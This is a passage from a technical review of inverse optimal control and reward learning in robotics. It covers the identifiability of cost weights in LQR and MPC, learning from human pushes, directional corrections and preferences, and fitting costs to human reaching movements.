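c_t(x, u) = −log P_t(u | x) + V_t(x) − V_{t+1}(x_{t+1})

where P_t is the observed probability and V_t is the cost still to come, with V_{T+1} = h. The observer can choose V_0, …, V_T freely, and each choice gives exactly one running cost that explains the behaviour. A simple count (which they make for an infinite horizon) shows why. With 100 states and 5 actions, the cost has 500 unknown numbers. The probabilities in each state sum to one, so the behaviour supplies only 400, and the missing 100 are the values of V.

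Knowing h fixes only the last V, so the ambiguity remains if the running cost may change from step to step. This is a problem for the time-varying weights that researchers have fitted to reaching. Cao and colleagues prove that if the running cost is the same at every step, a known h determines it up to a constant, under two conditions. The demonstrator must be able to reach every state in the same number of steps, and different plans must divide their time among the states in sufficiently different ways.

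One of their examples has three states. From A the system can go to B or C, from B only to A, and from C only to B. Over seven steps starting from A, one plan visits A, B and C respectively 3, 2 and 2 times, another 3, 3 and 1 times, and a third 4, 3 and 0 times. These three lists are linearly independent, so behaviour over this horizon is enough to determine the weights. Behaviour is not enough for a walker that strictly alternates left and right steps. All its plans of a given length contain the same number of left steps and the same number of right steps, so its behaviour can't show whether left steps cost more than right ones.

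These results depend heavily on randomness in the demonstrator's choices. The probabilities of the actions show how much worse the rejected ones are, whereas a demonstrator who always picks the best action shows only which action is best. Cao and colleagues point out that a reward given only for the observed action would then explain the behaviour, and ½(2u − d)² is a cost of this kind.

### LQR with and without an end

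Robots usually have known dynamics and a short list of cost features, so their behaviour leaves less ambiguity about the weights. Theorists understand the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) best, and in that case whether behaviour determines the weights depends on whether the time horizon is finite or infinite.

With an infinite horizon, the best controller is a single constant gain. Zhang and Ringh (2023), in *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators*, fixed the effort matrix R at the identity and found exactly when a different state matrix Q + ΔQ gives the same gain. Let xᵀPx be the cost still to come. There must be a nonzero symmetric ΔP with

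BᵀΔP = 0 and ΔQ = ΔP − AᵀΔPA

such that Q + ΔQ and P + ΔP still never give a negative cost. This is the trade again, with ψ = −xᵀΔPx. The first condition keeps the input out of ψ(x_{t+1}), so that no product of state and input appears.

Their example is in effect a mass on a line, with position p and velocity v:

p_{t+1} = p_t + v_t, v_{t+1} = v_t + u_t

For the running cost p² + u², the best controller is about u = −0.48p − 1.25v. Exactly the same controller is best for

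p² + c(2pv + v²) + u²

for any c between 0 and 1. The added term is c times the change in p² over the next step, and on an infinite horizon the mass comes to rest at the target whatever c is.

If the motion stops after a fixed number of steps, with no final-state penalty, the last input is zero under every one of these costs. The second-to-last input is also zero under p² + u², because it could affect only a velocity, which this cost does not penalise. With c = 0.5, the second-to-last input is u = −0.33p − 0.67v. This difference makes the two costs easy to tell apart, although they are indistinguishable on an infinite horizon.

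Zhang, Umenberger and Hu (2018), in *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, proved that behaviour can determine the state-cost matrix Q for a general class of linear systems. They assumed no final-state penalty, an input-cost matrix R equal to the identity, an invertible A, linearly independent columns in B, and inputs that can steer the system to any state. Under these assumptions, only one Q fits if the observer knows the feedback gain at every step and the motion has at least n + 2 states, where n is the number of state variables.

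The proof works backwards from the end. A change in Q can leave the second-last input the same only if it does not affect any direction in which a single input can push the state. To leave the input before that the same, it must also not affect the directions that an input reaches after two steps, and so on. Since the inputs can eventually push the state in every direction, any change in Q would alter the behaviour. The argument only requires the final-state penalty to be known, not to be zero.

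Recordings contain the robot's inputs but not its gains, so the observer also needs enough data. Zhang and colleagues count (N − 2)m informative numbers in a recording with N states and m inputs, and n(n + 1)/2 unknowns in Q, where n is the dimension of the state. For the mass, a recording with four states gives two numbers for three unknowns, so the observer needs a second recording or a longer one. The recordings must also differ enough from each other, which Zhang and colleagues check with a rank condition.

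Many engineers settle for any weights that reproduce the expert's behaviour, rather than trying to identify the expert's own. Nguyen and Dao (2026), in *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty*, note that infinite-horizon problems have infinitely many solutions when there are fewer independent inputs than state variables, so they look for any Q that reproduces the expert's gain. If the learner's machine differs from the expert's, even that may be impossible, because some stabilising gains are not optimal for any standard LQR cost. They therefore allow a product of state and input in the running cost. This makes the cost more flexible but less meaningful, because every linear controller u = −Kx is then optimal for some cost, such as ‖u + Kx‖².

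### Recovering the dynamics too

*Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation* (Yu and Ni, 2026) shows that the changing gain of a finite-horizon controller can reveal the dynamics as well as the cost.

The method has three stages. First, the observer uses recordings from at least n independent starting states to find the gain K at each moment and the matrix A − BK, which describes how the controlled system moves. Second, the observer compares moments with different gains. Because A and B do not change, any change in A − BK must come from the change in K, so the comparison determines B and then A. Third, the observer solves for the cost matrices using the optimality conditions, which are linear in those matrices once A and B are known.

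The four-move example with a distance feature has a discrete version of this. Keep the weights of 1 and 0.5, but raise the penalty weight to w = 3. The demonstrator then covers these shares of the remaining distance: 0.503, 0.514, 0.556 and 0.75. An observer who does not know the dynamics can write them as d_{t+1} = A·d_t − B·u_t, and the last two moves give

A − 0.556B = 0.444

A − 0.75B = 0.25

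Subtracting one from the other gives B = 1, and then A = 1.

The third stage needs an extra assumption. When a system has fewer inputs than state variables, different combinations of Q and the final-state matrix H can still fit the same behaviour. This affects ordinary robot arms, because an arm with a motor at every joint has twice as many state variables as inputs. Yu and Ni therefore assume H = αQ with a known number α, and fix the scale of R. They prove that the true A, B, Q, R and H are then the only ones that fit, provided that the gain varies enough and that no other Q and R of this form would satisfy the optimality conditions for the observed gain. The gain varies enough if it isn't constant in a system with one input, or if it varies in every input direction in a system with several.

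The example with w = 1 shows what goes wrong otherwise. Each move covers half of the remaining distance, so every moment gives the same equation:

A − 0.5B = 0.5

Both the true pair, A = 1 and B = 1, and the pair A = 1.5 and B = 2 satisfy this condition. The second pair also has a sensible cost, with weights of 1 on effort, 0.125 on squared distance and 0.5 on the squared miss. The gain is constant because w = 1 is the steady-state solution of the Riccati equation, so each backward step of the recursion returns the same matrix. This penalty is the best choice for a short-sighted planner but the worst for an observer, because the gain does not change as the motion nears its end.

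In this one-dimensional case, someone who knew that α is exactly 2 could still reject the second pair, because its ratio is 4. That conclusion would rest entirely on an assumption about the demonstrator. With several inputs, even knowing α is generally not enough to determine the weights.

A nearly constant gain is almost as bad. With w = 3, the first two shares differ by only 0.01, so a small measurement error would ruin an estimate of B based only on them. Most of the information is near the end, where the final-state penalty matters most.

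Yu and Ni simulated a system with four state variables, two inputs and noise of about 3% of the signal. With sixteen two-second demonstrations, the error in the weights was about 5%, and the error in the dynamics (the sum of the relative errors in A and B) was 0.063. With eight demonstrations of 0.2 seconds from smaller starting displacements, the error in the weights rose to 68% and the error in the dynamics to 1.94. Guessing zero for both A and B would give an error of 2, so the method had learned almost nothing about the dynamics. In a third test, they kept the two-second motions but fitted the cost to only the first tenth of a second. The dynamics were still accurate, but the error in the weights was 66%.

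These tests do not fully match the theory. The program assumed that Q and R are diagonal, which removes many of the competing costs. The last stage also depends on the value of α, which nobody could know for a human demonstrator.

### When the demonstrator keeps replanning

MPC hides the end of the motion even when the final-state penalty is not the steady-state one. Because the controller replans at every step, it never gets to the later gains. Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, worked out what remains. (This is a different Jin from the one in earlier sections.)

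Two counts limit what an observer can learn. Suppose the cost has p unknown numbers after normalisation, and the observer sees K inputs with m components each. The recordings then supply Km numbers, so the observer needs p ≤ Km. More data can fix this, but not the second limit. For linear dynamics, quadratic costs and no input limits, the first input always has the form

u = Mx + b

with the same M and b at every step. These contain mn + m numbers, so p ≤ m(n + 1). If the cost has no linear terms, b is zero and the limit drops to mn.

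For a two-joint arm near a resting pose, with n = 4 and m = 2, M has 8 entries but a full matrix Q has 10 unknowns, so no amount of MPC data can determine Q, even if R is known. The same is true for any number of joints, because the unknowns in Q always outnumber the entries in M by one per joint. If Q instead has only four separate weights, one on each squared state variable, there are fewer unknowns than entries in M. The weights still might not be determined uniquely, because the equations are polynomials and may have several solutions.

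In the four-move example, suppose a controller plans four moves ahead and always covers a fifth of the remaining distance. With w = 1, this behaviour fits an effort weight of 1 and a distance weight of 0, but it also fits an effort weight of 2 and a distance weight of about 0.051. M is a single number here, so it cannot determine both weights.

To learn more about the cost, the observer has to record a state outside the affine hull of the states already observed. The affine hull is the smallest flat set that contains those states, which is a line for two states and a plane for three that are not in a line. Once the observer knows the inputs at two states, the formula Mx + b gives the inputs everywhere on the line through them. A third state on that line therefore only helps to average out noise.

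Every cost that reproduces the observed inputs also predicts the right input throughout the hull, even if it is not the true cost. Jin and colleagues prove that outside the hull, the error is at most the distance from the hull times the size of the difference between the two matrices M. If only the linear terms of the cost are unknown, as when the weights are known but the goal is not, one observation is enough to predict the input in every state. Even then, the observer could not tell a more distant goal from a constant preference for pushing in that direction.

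In their experiment, a simulated controller with two state variables and one input planned ten steps ahead, and the observer saw eight of its inputs. The unknown Q had three entries, one more than the limit allows, so the observer could not recover it. To test the learned cost further, Jin and colleagues shortened the planning horizon and compared predictions for 1,000 new states. The table gives the mean error in the predicted input.

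| Method | Planning 4 steps | Planning 2 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Learn a cost, then replan | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Copy the observed controller | 0.70 | 1.86 |
| Learn a cost, treating the recording as one plan | 0.33 | 0.79 |

A wrong cost can thus be much more useful than a copied controller, although the copy could not adapt here because it has no horizon to change. The wrong cost still produces errors, and these could have been different, because a family of matrices fits the recording and its members predict different behaviour at other horizons. In the four-move example, both costs give a move of a fifth of the distance, but if the controller plans only two moves ahead, one covers 33% of the distance per move and the other 26%.

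### The true cost or just the right behaviour

Whether the observer needs the true cost depends on what will change. The table uses the first trade in this section, with θ = w = 1, and has one column for each cost, showing where the point ends. The true cost is u² at each move and (1 − x_4)² at the end. The traded cost is 1.5u² + xu at each move and 0.5(x_4 − 2)² − 1 at the end.

| Situation | True cost | Traded cost |
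|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Start at 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Two moves instead of four | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Each unit of input moves the robot twice as far | 0.94 | 1.28 |
| Engineer moves the goal one unit further away | 1.60 | 1.20 |

Changing the start or the horizon causes no error, because the added terms still cancel. They don't cancel in the new body, because 2xu + u² equals the change in x² only if each unit of input moves the robot by one unit. As a result, the robot overshoots the goal by 0.28. The cost ½(2u − d)² fails in a similar way. Minimising it still gives an input of half the remaining distance, which takes the new body to the goal in one move, whereas minimising the cost it came from would move the robot 73% of the way.

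An engineer can avoid this failure by storing the added term as ψ(x_{t+1}) − ψ(x_t), without using the dynamics to rewrite it in terms of the input. The term then cancels whatever the robot's body, and Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this form is safe. But a learning method that takes features of state and input cannot identify which part of the cost it learns is such a term.

Moving the goal fails for a different reason. In the true cost, the goal appears in one place, where the engineer can edit it. In the traded cost, the penalty has its minimum at 2, and the running cost rises as the robot moves away from 0. Shifting the minimum to 3 doesn't change the running cost, and the robot stops at 1.2.

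Cao and colleagues justify the search for the true reward with the Lucas critique from economics, which holds that a model of people's old decisions fails when the rules around them change. Obermayer and Muckler make much the same argument. However, a criterion recovered from one machine may be only one of many that fit the behaviour.

Watching the same demonstrator on a second machine can resolve the ambiguity. In the table's example, one recording on the second machine would distinguish the two costs, since one predicts an end point of 0.94 and the other 1.28. Cao and colleagues prove a more general result for demonstrators who choose actions with some randomness. If two sets of dynamics, or two discount rates, differ enough, the behaviour under both determines the reward up to a constant. Whether they differ enough depends on a condition on a system of linear equations. When the two machines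 are nearly alike, small errors in the observed probabilities become large errors in the reward.

### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

A laboratory can often change a robot's load or the friction of an object easily, while each demonstration takes a skilled person's time. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) therefore let the learner choose the dynamics for the next demonstration from a fixed set. Their reward is a weighted sum of known features, as in most of robotics.

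For each set of dynamics, one can measure how strongly the best behaviour responds to a small change in the weights. If a change in some direction has no effect, demonstrations under those dynamics give no information about that direction. Such directions come from reward shaping and from states that the demonstrator cannot reach. They differ between dynamics, so demonstrations under one set can provide information that demonstrations under another do not.

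The method tries each of the available dynamics in turn until it has a rough estimate of the weights. It then picks the dynamics in which behaviour depends most on the directions in weight space that are still most uncertain. Villin and colleagues evaluate the result by a robot's worst loss across the available dynamics, measured under the demonstrator's own reward. They prove that this loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, at a rate that does not depend on the number of available dynamics. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

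The guarantee assumes a demonstrator who is optimal up to a known amount of randomness. If that assumption is wrong, an error remains that is proportional to how far the demonstrator is from optimal. Some combinations of weights may also have no effect on behaviour under any of the available dynamics, so no choice of demonstrations can reveal them. Not knowing them is harmless as long as the robot stays within those dynamics, but they can matter in a body or task outside them, and there the error no longer goes to zero.

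## Learning weights from a person's corrections and choices

Many robots are hard for most people to control well enough to demonstrate a task. Demonstrating a motion on a humanoid means coordinating all its joints at once, and flying a quadrotor through a gate takes practice. But someone who has never flown a quadrotor can see that it is too low and press a key to push it up. Learning from corrections relies on this ability to notice and fix a fault. The robot plans a motion with its current weights, a person improves part of it, and the robot adjusts the weights and plans again.

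### A push as evidence about the cost

Robot arms that work near people usually treat a push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the most common approach, the arm behaves as if a spring and a damper connected it to its planned path. It gives way when someone pushes and goes back when they let go, so a person who wants a cup carried lower has to hold the arm down all the way. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, argue that people often push because the robot's cost is wrong, and use the push to change the weights during the task. Their method has four steps:

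1. The arm follows the plan ξ that is best under the current weights, until a person pushes it.
2. The method bends the plan into ξ′ = ξ + μA⁻¹U and assumes that this is the motion the person wants.
3. It changes the weights from θ to θ − α(Φ′ − Φ), where Φ′ and Φ are the feature totals of the bent and the original plan.
4. The planner finds the best motion for the new weights, and the arm continues along it.

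U contains the push at the time step when it happened and zeros elsewhere, and μ sets how far a push of a given strength bends the plan. The matrix A spreads the bend over neighbouring steps. For example, if A measures squared velocity and the plan has five points with its two ends fixed, a push that moves the middle point by 2 cm also moves the points on either side by 1 cm.

Step 3 raises the weight of any feature that the push reduced. If someone pushes the cup down, the total for height above the table falls, so the weight on height rises and the arm stays low for the rest of the task. The update has the same form as the maximum-entropy gradient, with the bent plan as the demonstration and the current plan in place of the model's average.

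In the four-move example, suppose the person wants θ = 1 and the robot starts at θ = 4, with w = 1 and four planned moves of 0.125. A push changes the plan to the four moves of 0.2 that the person wants. The effort total rises from 0.0625 to 0.16, so with α = 20, θ falls by 1.95, from 4 to 2.05. A second push to moves of 0.2 lowers θ to 1.04.

But the size of each push matters. The first push lengthened every move by 0.075. If the person pushes just as hard when the effort weight is already 1.04, the weight drops to about −1.8, and a negative weight leaves no best plan.

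### Two studies with a robot arm

Losey and colleagues tested the method with people who pushed a seven-jointed arm as it carried a cup. In the first study, 10 people worked with an arm that tilted the cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. The researchers chose the correct behaviour and showed it to each person beforehand so they could compare the results with a known cost.

Compared with impedance control, learning significantly reduced the force people used, the time they spent pushing and the cost of the motion. On a seven-point scale, people rated the robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 with learning and 1.7 without. They did not find the learning robot more predictable. One person said that after a hard push "it would seem to fall into another mode".

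Impedance control cannot learn, so this study shows only that learning is better than not learning. A tougher comparison, run in simulation, used a robot that kept the bent plan but did not change its weights. That robot needed more corrections because each push fixed only the nearby part of the path.

When people push a robot, they often change things they did not mean to. Someone who pulls a cup down may also tilt it, and the robot then learns a preference for tilted cups. Losey and colleagues therefore tried changing only one weight per push, the weight of the feature whose total changed most. They first tested this on a simulated person who tended to pull the robot towards their own body by accident. This person had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps when every weight could change, and 3.56 when only one could.

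In the second study, 12 people compared the two rules. When both the cup's angle and its height were wrong, changing one weight at a time produced final weights closer to the correct ones. When only the height was wrong, this rule preserved the cup's angle but learned the height less accurately. Across both tasks it made fewer changes in the wrong direction, and people noticed that they had less to undo. But it did not significantly reduce the force they applied or the time they spent on corrections. The researchers had told people which rule the robot was using, which may have influenced their ratings.

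### A push needs only a direction

Jin and colleagues, in their 2020 work on directional corrections, avoid the problem of push size by ignoring it. They assume only that a push a on the robot's inputs points towards lower cost under the weights θ* that the person has in mind:

aᵀ∇J(θ*) < 0

The gradient has the form H_1θ* + H_2∇h, as in the section on the final-state penalty, so this condition becomes

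gᵀθ* + b < 0, with g = H_1ᵀa and b = aᵀH_2∇h

The robot can calculate g and b from its own plan and the push, so each push gives a linear inequality that the unknown weights must satisfy. This inequality rules out all weights on one side of a flat boundary in the space of possible weights.

For the four-move example at θ = 4 and w = 1, the moves are 0.125 and the point ends at 0.5. The gradient of the person's cost with respect to any one move is

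2θ* × 0.125 − 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25θ* − 1

A forward push has a > 0, so the inequality a(0.25θ* − 1) < 0 reduces to θ* < 4, whatever the size of a. A backward push would have given θ* > 4.

The boundary passes through the current guess because the robot's plan is optimal for that guess, so the gradient there is zero. This holds for any number of weights as long as the plan isn't at a limit. If it is, the cut can be more useful. For example, with the earlier motor limit of 0.2 per move, a gradient-based bilevel search gets stuck at θ = 0.5. A backward push there gives 0.4θ* − 0.4 > 0, or θ* > 1, which moves the search past the range where the plan stays at the limit.

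The known penalty h enters only through the offset b, which is −a in the first example. Without this offset, every boundary would pass through the point where all weights are zero, and the robot could learn only the ratios of the weights from pushes. As with demonstrations, a wrong h therefore gives weights on the wrong scale.

Ignoring the size of the push also makes it much easier to give a valid one. A method that uses the size needs the pushed motion itself to have a lower cost than the original, so pushes must get smaller as the robot approaches the right behaviour. For a person who wants θ = 1, a forward push on a single move must be smaller than 0.375 when the robot is at θ = 4, and smaller than about 0.02 when it is at θ = 1.1. With directional corrections, a forward push of any size is valid in both cases.

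### Choosing the next guess

The robot starts with a range for each weight, wide enough to include the true value. Each push cuts away part of the region of possible weights, and the robot chooses a new guess from what remains. The next cut will pass through that guess. If the guess is near a corner, the cut might remove only a small part of the region. The robot can't control the direction of the push, so it picks a guess near the middle.

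Jin and colleagues use the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region. Write the ellipsoid as all points Bz + d with ‖z‖ ≤ 1. Its volume grows with the determinant of B, and it satisfies the inequality from push j when

‖Bg_j‖ + g_jᵀd ≤ −b_j

Maximising log det B under these conditions is a convex problem that standard solvers handle quickly, and the resulting d is the next guess. With a single weight, the ellipsoid is the whole remaining interval and the method is a binary search. If the initial range in the four-move example is 0 to 8, the first guess is 4. A forward push leaves 0 to 4, so the next guess is 2, and another forward push leads to a third guess of 1.

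Jin and colleagues state that, with r weights, each cut leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/r of the volume, which gives an upper limit on the number of pushes needed to reach a chosen volume. This fraction is too small for one or two weights. With one weight, for example, the formula gives zero, but a cut through the middle of an interval leaves half of it. The volume still shrinks exponentially. For a simulated pendulum with four weights between 0 and 5, the limit was 55 pushes, but the weights settled after about 20 and the motion after about 10.

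The remaining region of possible weights can have a tiny volume and still leave the weights uncertain, because it can be long and thin. If features are redundant, such as effort listed twice with weights p and q, pushes can bound only p + q. The region then shrinks to a thin strip along p + q = 1, and its area approaches zero although p could still be anything from 0 to 1.

### Two games and a real quadrotor

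Jin and colleagues recruited 17 volunteers from an engineering college to play two computer games. In one, a two-link arm had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. In the other, a quadrotor had to fly through a gate and land. The cost functions contained only general quadratics in the joint angles or position, an effort term and a fixed final-state penalty, with no information about the obstacle or the gate. Players watched each motion and pressed keys to correct the robot. They played five rounds of each game with a method that used only the direction of each correction and five with one that also used its size. A round failed if it took more than 20 corrections for the arm or 15 for the quadrotor.

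| | Arm: direction only | Arm: with size | Quadrotor: direction only | Quadrotor: with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 97.7% | 80% | 94% | 82% |
| Corrections per successful round | 3.7 | 11.2 | 3.3 | 12.2 |
| Failed rounds before steady success | 0 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.24 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the last one for the quadrotor. However, the games put the other method at a disadvantage. Its inventors designed it for people who push on a real arm and feel its resistance, whereas the players had to set the size of a push by how long they held down a key.

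One round of the arm game shows that success can require little information. The weight on the second joint's angle could be anywhere from −3 to 3, so the first guess was the midpoint, 0. The player pressed a key that turned this joint anticlockwise, which narrowed the range to between −3 and 0 and moved the guess to −1.5. After two more pushes, the arm cleared the obstacle. The three pushes gave only three inequalities, too few to determine five weights, but the player had no reason to continue once the arm reached the target.

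The researchers also tried the method on a small real quadrotor, in a single run of four flights with one person who had practised on the game. On the first flight the quadrotor passed to the right of the gate, and the person pushed it left. On the second it flew too low, and they pushed it up. On the third it came too close to the left pillar and made an emergency stop, but the person had already pushed it to the right, so the method could still use that correction. On the fourth it flew through the gate and landed on the target.

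### Pushes in the wrong direction

A wrong push can remove the correct weights, and the method never restores weights it has removed. Suppose the person in the four-move example wants θ = 1 but pushes backwards by mistake at θ = 4. The range becomes 4 to 8. However many correct pushes follow, the guesses can only fall towards 4, and the point keeps stopping about halfway to the goal.

Jin and colleagues therefore assume only that pushes point the right way on average. The robot collects several pushes on the same plan, during one run or over several, and makes a single cut with their average. But the average of a few pushes can still be wrong. If each push has the same size and independently points the right way 80% of the time, the average of five is wrong about 6% of the time. Over ten cuts, all of them are right about 55% of the time, compared with 11% if each cut uses a single push.

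Averaging does not correct consistent errors, such as a habit of pulling the arm towards oneself. It also fails if the person has more than one good motion in mind. A robot can pass an obstacle on either side, and someone who pushes it left on one run and right on the next may leave a region that contains no suitable weights.

*Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) applies the same kind of cut to the parameters of a safety constraint in MPC. It adds a way to detect when the initial range does not contain the right parameters, so that an engineer can widen the range or reconsider the model.

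### Caring about something no feature expresses

A robot can learn the wrong thing from an accurate push if its cost function lacks the feature the person cares about. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a woman who pushes a robot arm away from her body. The robot's cost function has a feature for height above the table but none for distance from people. Her push also happens to lower the arm slightly, so the robot learns to stay close to the table.

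Their solution is to check whether the push was an efficient way to change the features the robot knows about. The robot looks for the smallest push u* that would have changed the feature totals by the same amount as the actual push u, and calculates its confidence as

β = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of input components. Consider a push in two dimensions, of 1 unit down and 3 units sideways. A push of 1 unit straight down would have changed the height just as much, so β = 2/(2 × (10 − 1)) = 0.11. If the sideways part is only 0.3 units, β is about 11, and it is much more plausible that the person wanted to change the height.

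To interpret these values, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push a robot arm once per run, each time to correct a particular feature. They calculated β with and without that feature in the robot's list, and found that it was significantly higher when the feature was included. From the two sets of values they estimated the probability that a push with a given β concerned a feature in the robot's cost. The robot then makes the usual weight update but scales it down when the push is probably irrelevant to those features.

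In a second experiment, 12 people corrected the arm in four tasks. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, the cautious update led to significantly better motions than the usual one. When the robot had the feature, the results did not differ significantly, so the cautious update did not noticeably slow useful learning.

The formula's weakness is that it depends on the absolute size of the wasted effort. A push of 10 units down and 3 sideways is well aimed, yet it gets the same confidence, 0.11, as the weak push that went mostly sideways. The robot may therefore respond less to a firm correction than to a gentle one.

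A robot that ignores a push it cannot explain avoids learning the wrong lesson, but it does not give the person what they want. Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to find out why the robot cannot explain the push. The robot may lack the relevant feature, or it may have learned the feature in a way that does not carry over to a new scene. For example, a robot that learned to avoid a laptop in one place may not recognise that the rule still applies after someone moves the laptop.

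To tell these cases apart, the robot shifts its original path and the corrected one back to where the laptop used to be. In a simulation, the known features were zero on both paths before the shift. After it, the laptop feature was 20.13 on the original path and 18.6 on the corrected one, while the vase feature stayed at zero. The laptop feature could therefore explain the push, so the robot moved that feature to the laptop's new position. If no shifted feature explains the push, the robot asks the person for examples of a new one, using a method that Bobu and other colleagues published in 2021.

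The demonstration used a simulated arm and two objects. It assumed that each correction concerns one feature and that an engineer has set a suitable confidence threshold. Lourenço and colleagues acknowledge that low confidence may also come from a wrong model of how people push.

Researchers are still looking for more information in corrections. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) uses when a person steps in, and *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) uses changes to the robot's surroundings. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) links corrections to preferences, which can also be used to learn costs without anyone pushing the robot.

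### Choosing between two motions

People can often say which of two motions they prefer even when they could not improve either. If the cost is a weighted sum, such a choice also gives a linear inequality in the weights. Suppose the robot in the four-move example shows two plans, one with moves of 0.125 and one with moves of 0.25. With w = 1, the first costs 0.0625θ + 0.25 and the second costs 0.25θ, so someone who prefers the second must have a θ below 1.33. The boundary set by a choice, unlike one set by a push, need not pass through the current guess.

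Since people are inconsistent, most methods use probabilities instead of strict cuts. In Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025), *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, the probability that someone prefers motion 1 to motion 2 is

1/(1 + exp(J_1 − J_2))

The method finds the weights that make the recorded choices most probable, with a small penalty on large weights. This is logistic regression, a standard technique for yes-or-no data. An MPC controller can minimise J directly because J gives each motion its own cost, which a model that could only compare pairs would not do.

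Krupa and colleagues tested this on a simulated row of three masses connected by springs, with a force on each of the two outer masses. They generated the choices using a quadratic cost with known weights, then used the method to learn a quadratic cost from those choices. The table gives the results for different numbers of comparisons, all drawn from the same 50 motions. The last column is the average true cost of the controller's motions, relative to that of a controller that uses the true weights.

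| Comparisons | Choices predicted correctly | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 82.6% | 1.83 |
| 20 | 92.0% | 1.36 |
| 60 | 94.8% | 1.11 |
| 100 | 95.0% | 1.23 |
| 400 | 99.4% | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 1.01 |

Predicting choices is a weak test of a cost. Random weights predicted more than four out of five choices correctly, presumably because many of the pairs were easy. Going from 60 to 100 comparisons slightly improved the predictions but made the controller worse. The percentages are also slightly inflated, because Krupa and colleagues trained 20 versions for each row and kept the one that did best on the test pairs.

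The learned weights were often quite different from the true ones. The learned costs usually put large weights on products of different state variables, which the true cost did not include. The controller still behaved almost identically, much like the controllers with unidentifiable costs in the previous section.

In a second test, the simulated person preferred whichever motion settled faster and, in a tie, the one with the smaller peak force. No quadratic cost can express this preference exactly, and accuracy levelled off at about 94 to 95%. Learning from 1,000 comparisons cut the median settling time from 10 steps to 8 but raised the average peak force from 0.52 to 2.38. Learning from only 20 comparisons raised the median settling time to 16 steps, which was worse than using no preference data. Formulas made all the choices in both tests, so the tests did not include the contradictory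 choices that real people sometimes make or the work of comparing hundreds of pairs of motions.

### When the robot cannot predict the features

Krupa and colleagues could calculate the features of any motion from the system's dynamics. This is impossible for a powered exoskeleton, a frame that helps someone walk. The features that matter may include how tired the wearer gets, and nobody knows how a setting will affect a particular person until that person has tried it.

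Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, learn two models at once. One predicts how a device's settings affect its wearer, and the other predicts how much the wearer values those effects. The wearer tries a new setting and says whether it is better than the previous one, so each comparison needs only one new trial.

To choose the next setting, the method predicts the possible effects and answers from one trial of each candidate, and how they would change both models. It then picks the candidate that should most reduce uncertainty about the settings that are hardest to rank against the current one.

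Park and Collins tested the method on 30 simulated users with eight relevant effects each. To predict 90% of choices correctly, it needed 413 comparisons, compared with 958 with random settings and 563 with a standard method that picks the most informative comparison for the preference model alone. At their estimate of two minutes per trial, 413 comparisons would still take nearly 14 hours. If the test includes only pairs with a reasonably clear difference, about 50 comparisons, or less than two hours, are enough.

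They also compared a weighted sum with a more flexible model of what users value. The weighted sum never reached 90% accuracy, no matter how many comparisons it received. But the simulated users had nonlinear preferences by design, so this result is weak evidence about real wearers.

Leaving out an effect that users cared about sharply increased the errors, while adding irrelevant effects increased them only slightly. Park and Collins recommend keeping any effect that could plausibly matter but not adding every available measurement. They have not yet tested the method with people, and such a test could not compare the result with users' true preferences, which are known only for simulated users.

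## How well learned costs predict human movement

In a simulation, researchers can compare the learned weights with the ones they put in. They can't observe a person's weights, or be sure that the person has any, so the evidence that people minimise a weighted sum of costs is indirect. It comes from testing whether a planner with the learned weights reproduces human movements, preferably held-out ones that were not used in the fitting.

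### Touching a bar with eyes closed

Berret and colleagues asked 20 people to sit in front of a tall vertical bar, close their eyes and quickly touch it with a fingertip at any height. Each person did this 20 times from each of five starting postures. Letting people choose the height helps to distinguish between costs. In simulations, minimising the jerk of the hand and minimising changes in torque gave nearly the same paths to a fixed point but clearly different paths to a bar.

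For each person, Berret and colleagues fitted one constant set of weights on eight features to the average movements from the five postures. They used a derivative-free bilevel search and solved about 10,000 forward problems in all. The fitting error, which combines errors in the position and curvature of the fingertip's path, ranged from 1.7 to 6.5 cm and averaged 3.6 cm.

For 15 of the 20 people, the cost consisted mainly of energy (the absolute work of the joint torques) and squared joint acceleration. Energy had no weight in the fits for two people. These were the two whose touches were scattered unusually widely along the bar, and their fits were poor, with errors of 6.1 and 6.2 cm. This suggests that the method can detect people who are doing something different, although someone else had the worst fit.

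Berret and colleagues then fixed the ratio of the energy weight to the acceleration weight at 10 to 1 for everyone. With this mix, the predicted touch point was about 8 cm from the real one on average, compared with 5 cm for acceleration alone and 11 cm for energy alone. The mix predicted the shape of the path better than either cost did alone. Acceleration alone bent the path the wrong way from two of the postures, and energy alone bent it too far. People still spent longer slowing down than the mix predicted, from every posture.

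The same movements had suggested the ratio, so these were not held-out predictions. The planner also received the measured duration of each movement, so the cost did not have to predict how fast people reach. Berret and colleagues did test the mix on two other tasks. It accurately predicted reaches to fixed points, and when two people reached for a bar in the horizontal plane, it did better than costs based on torque change or muscle commands.

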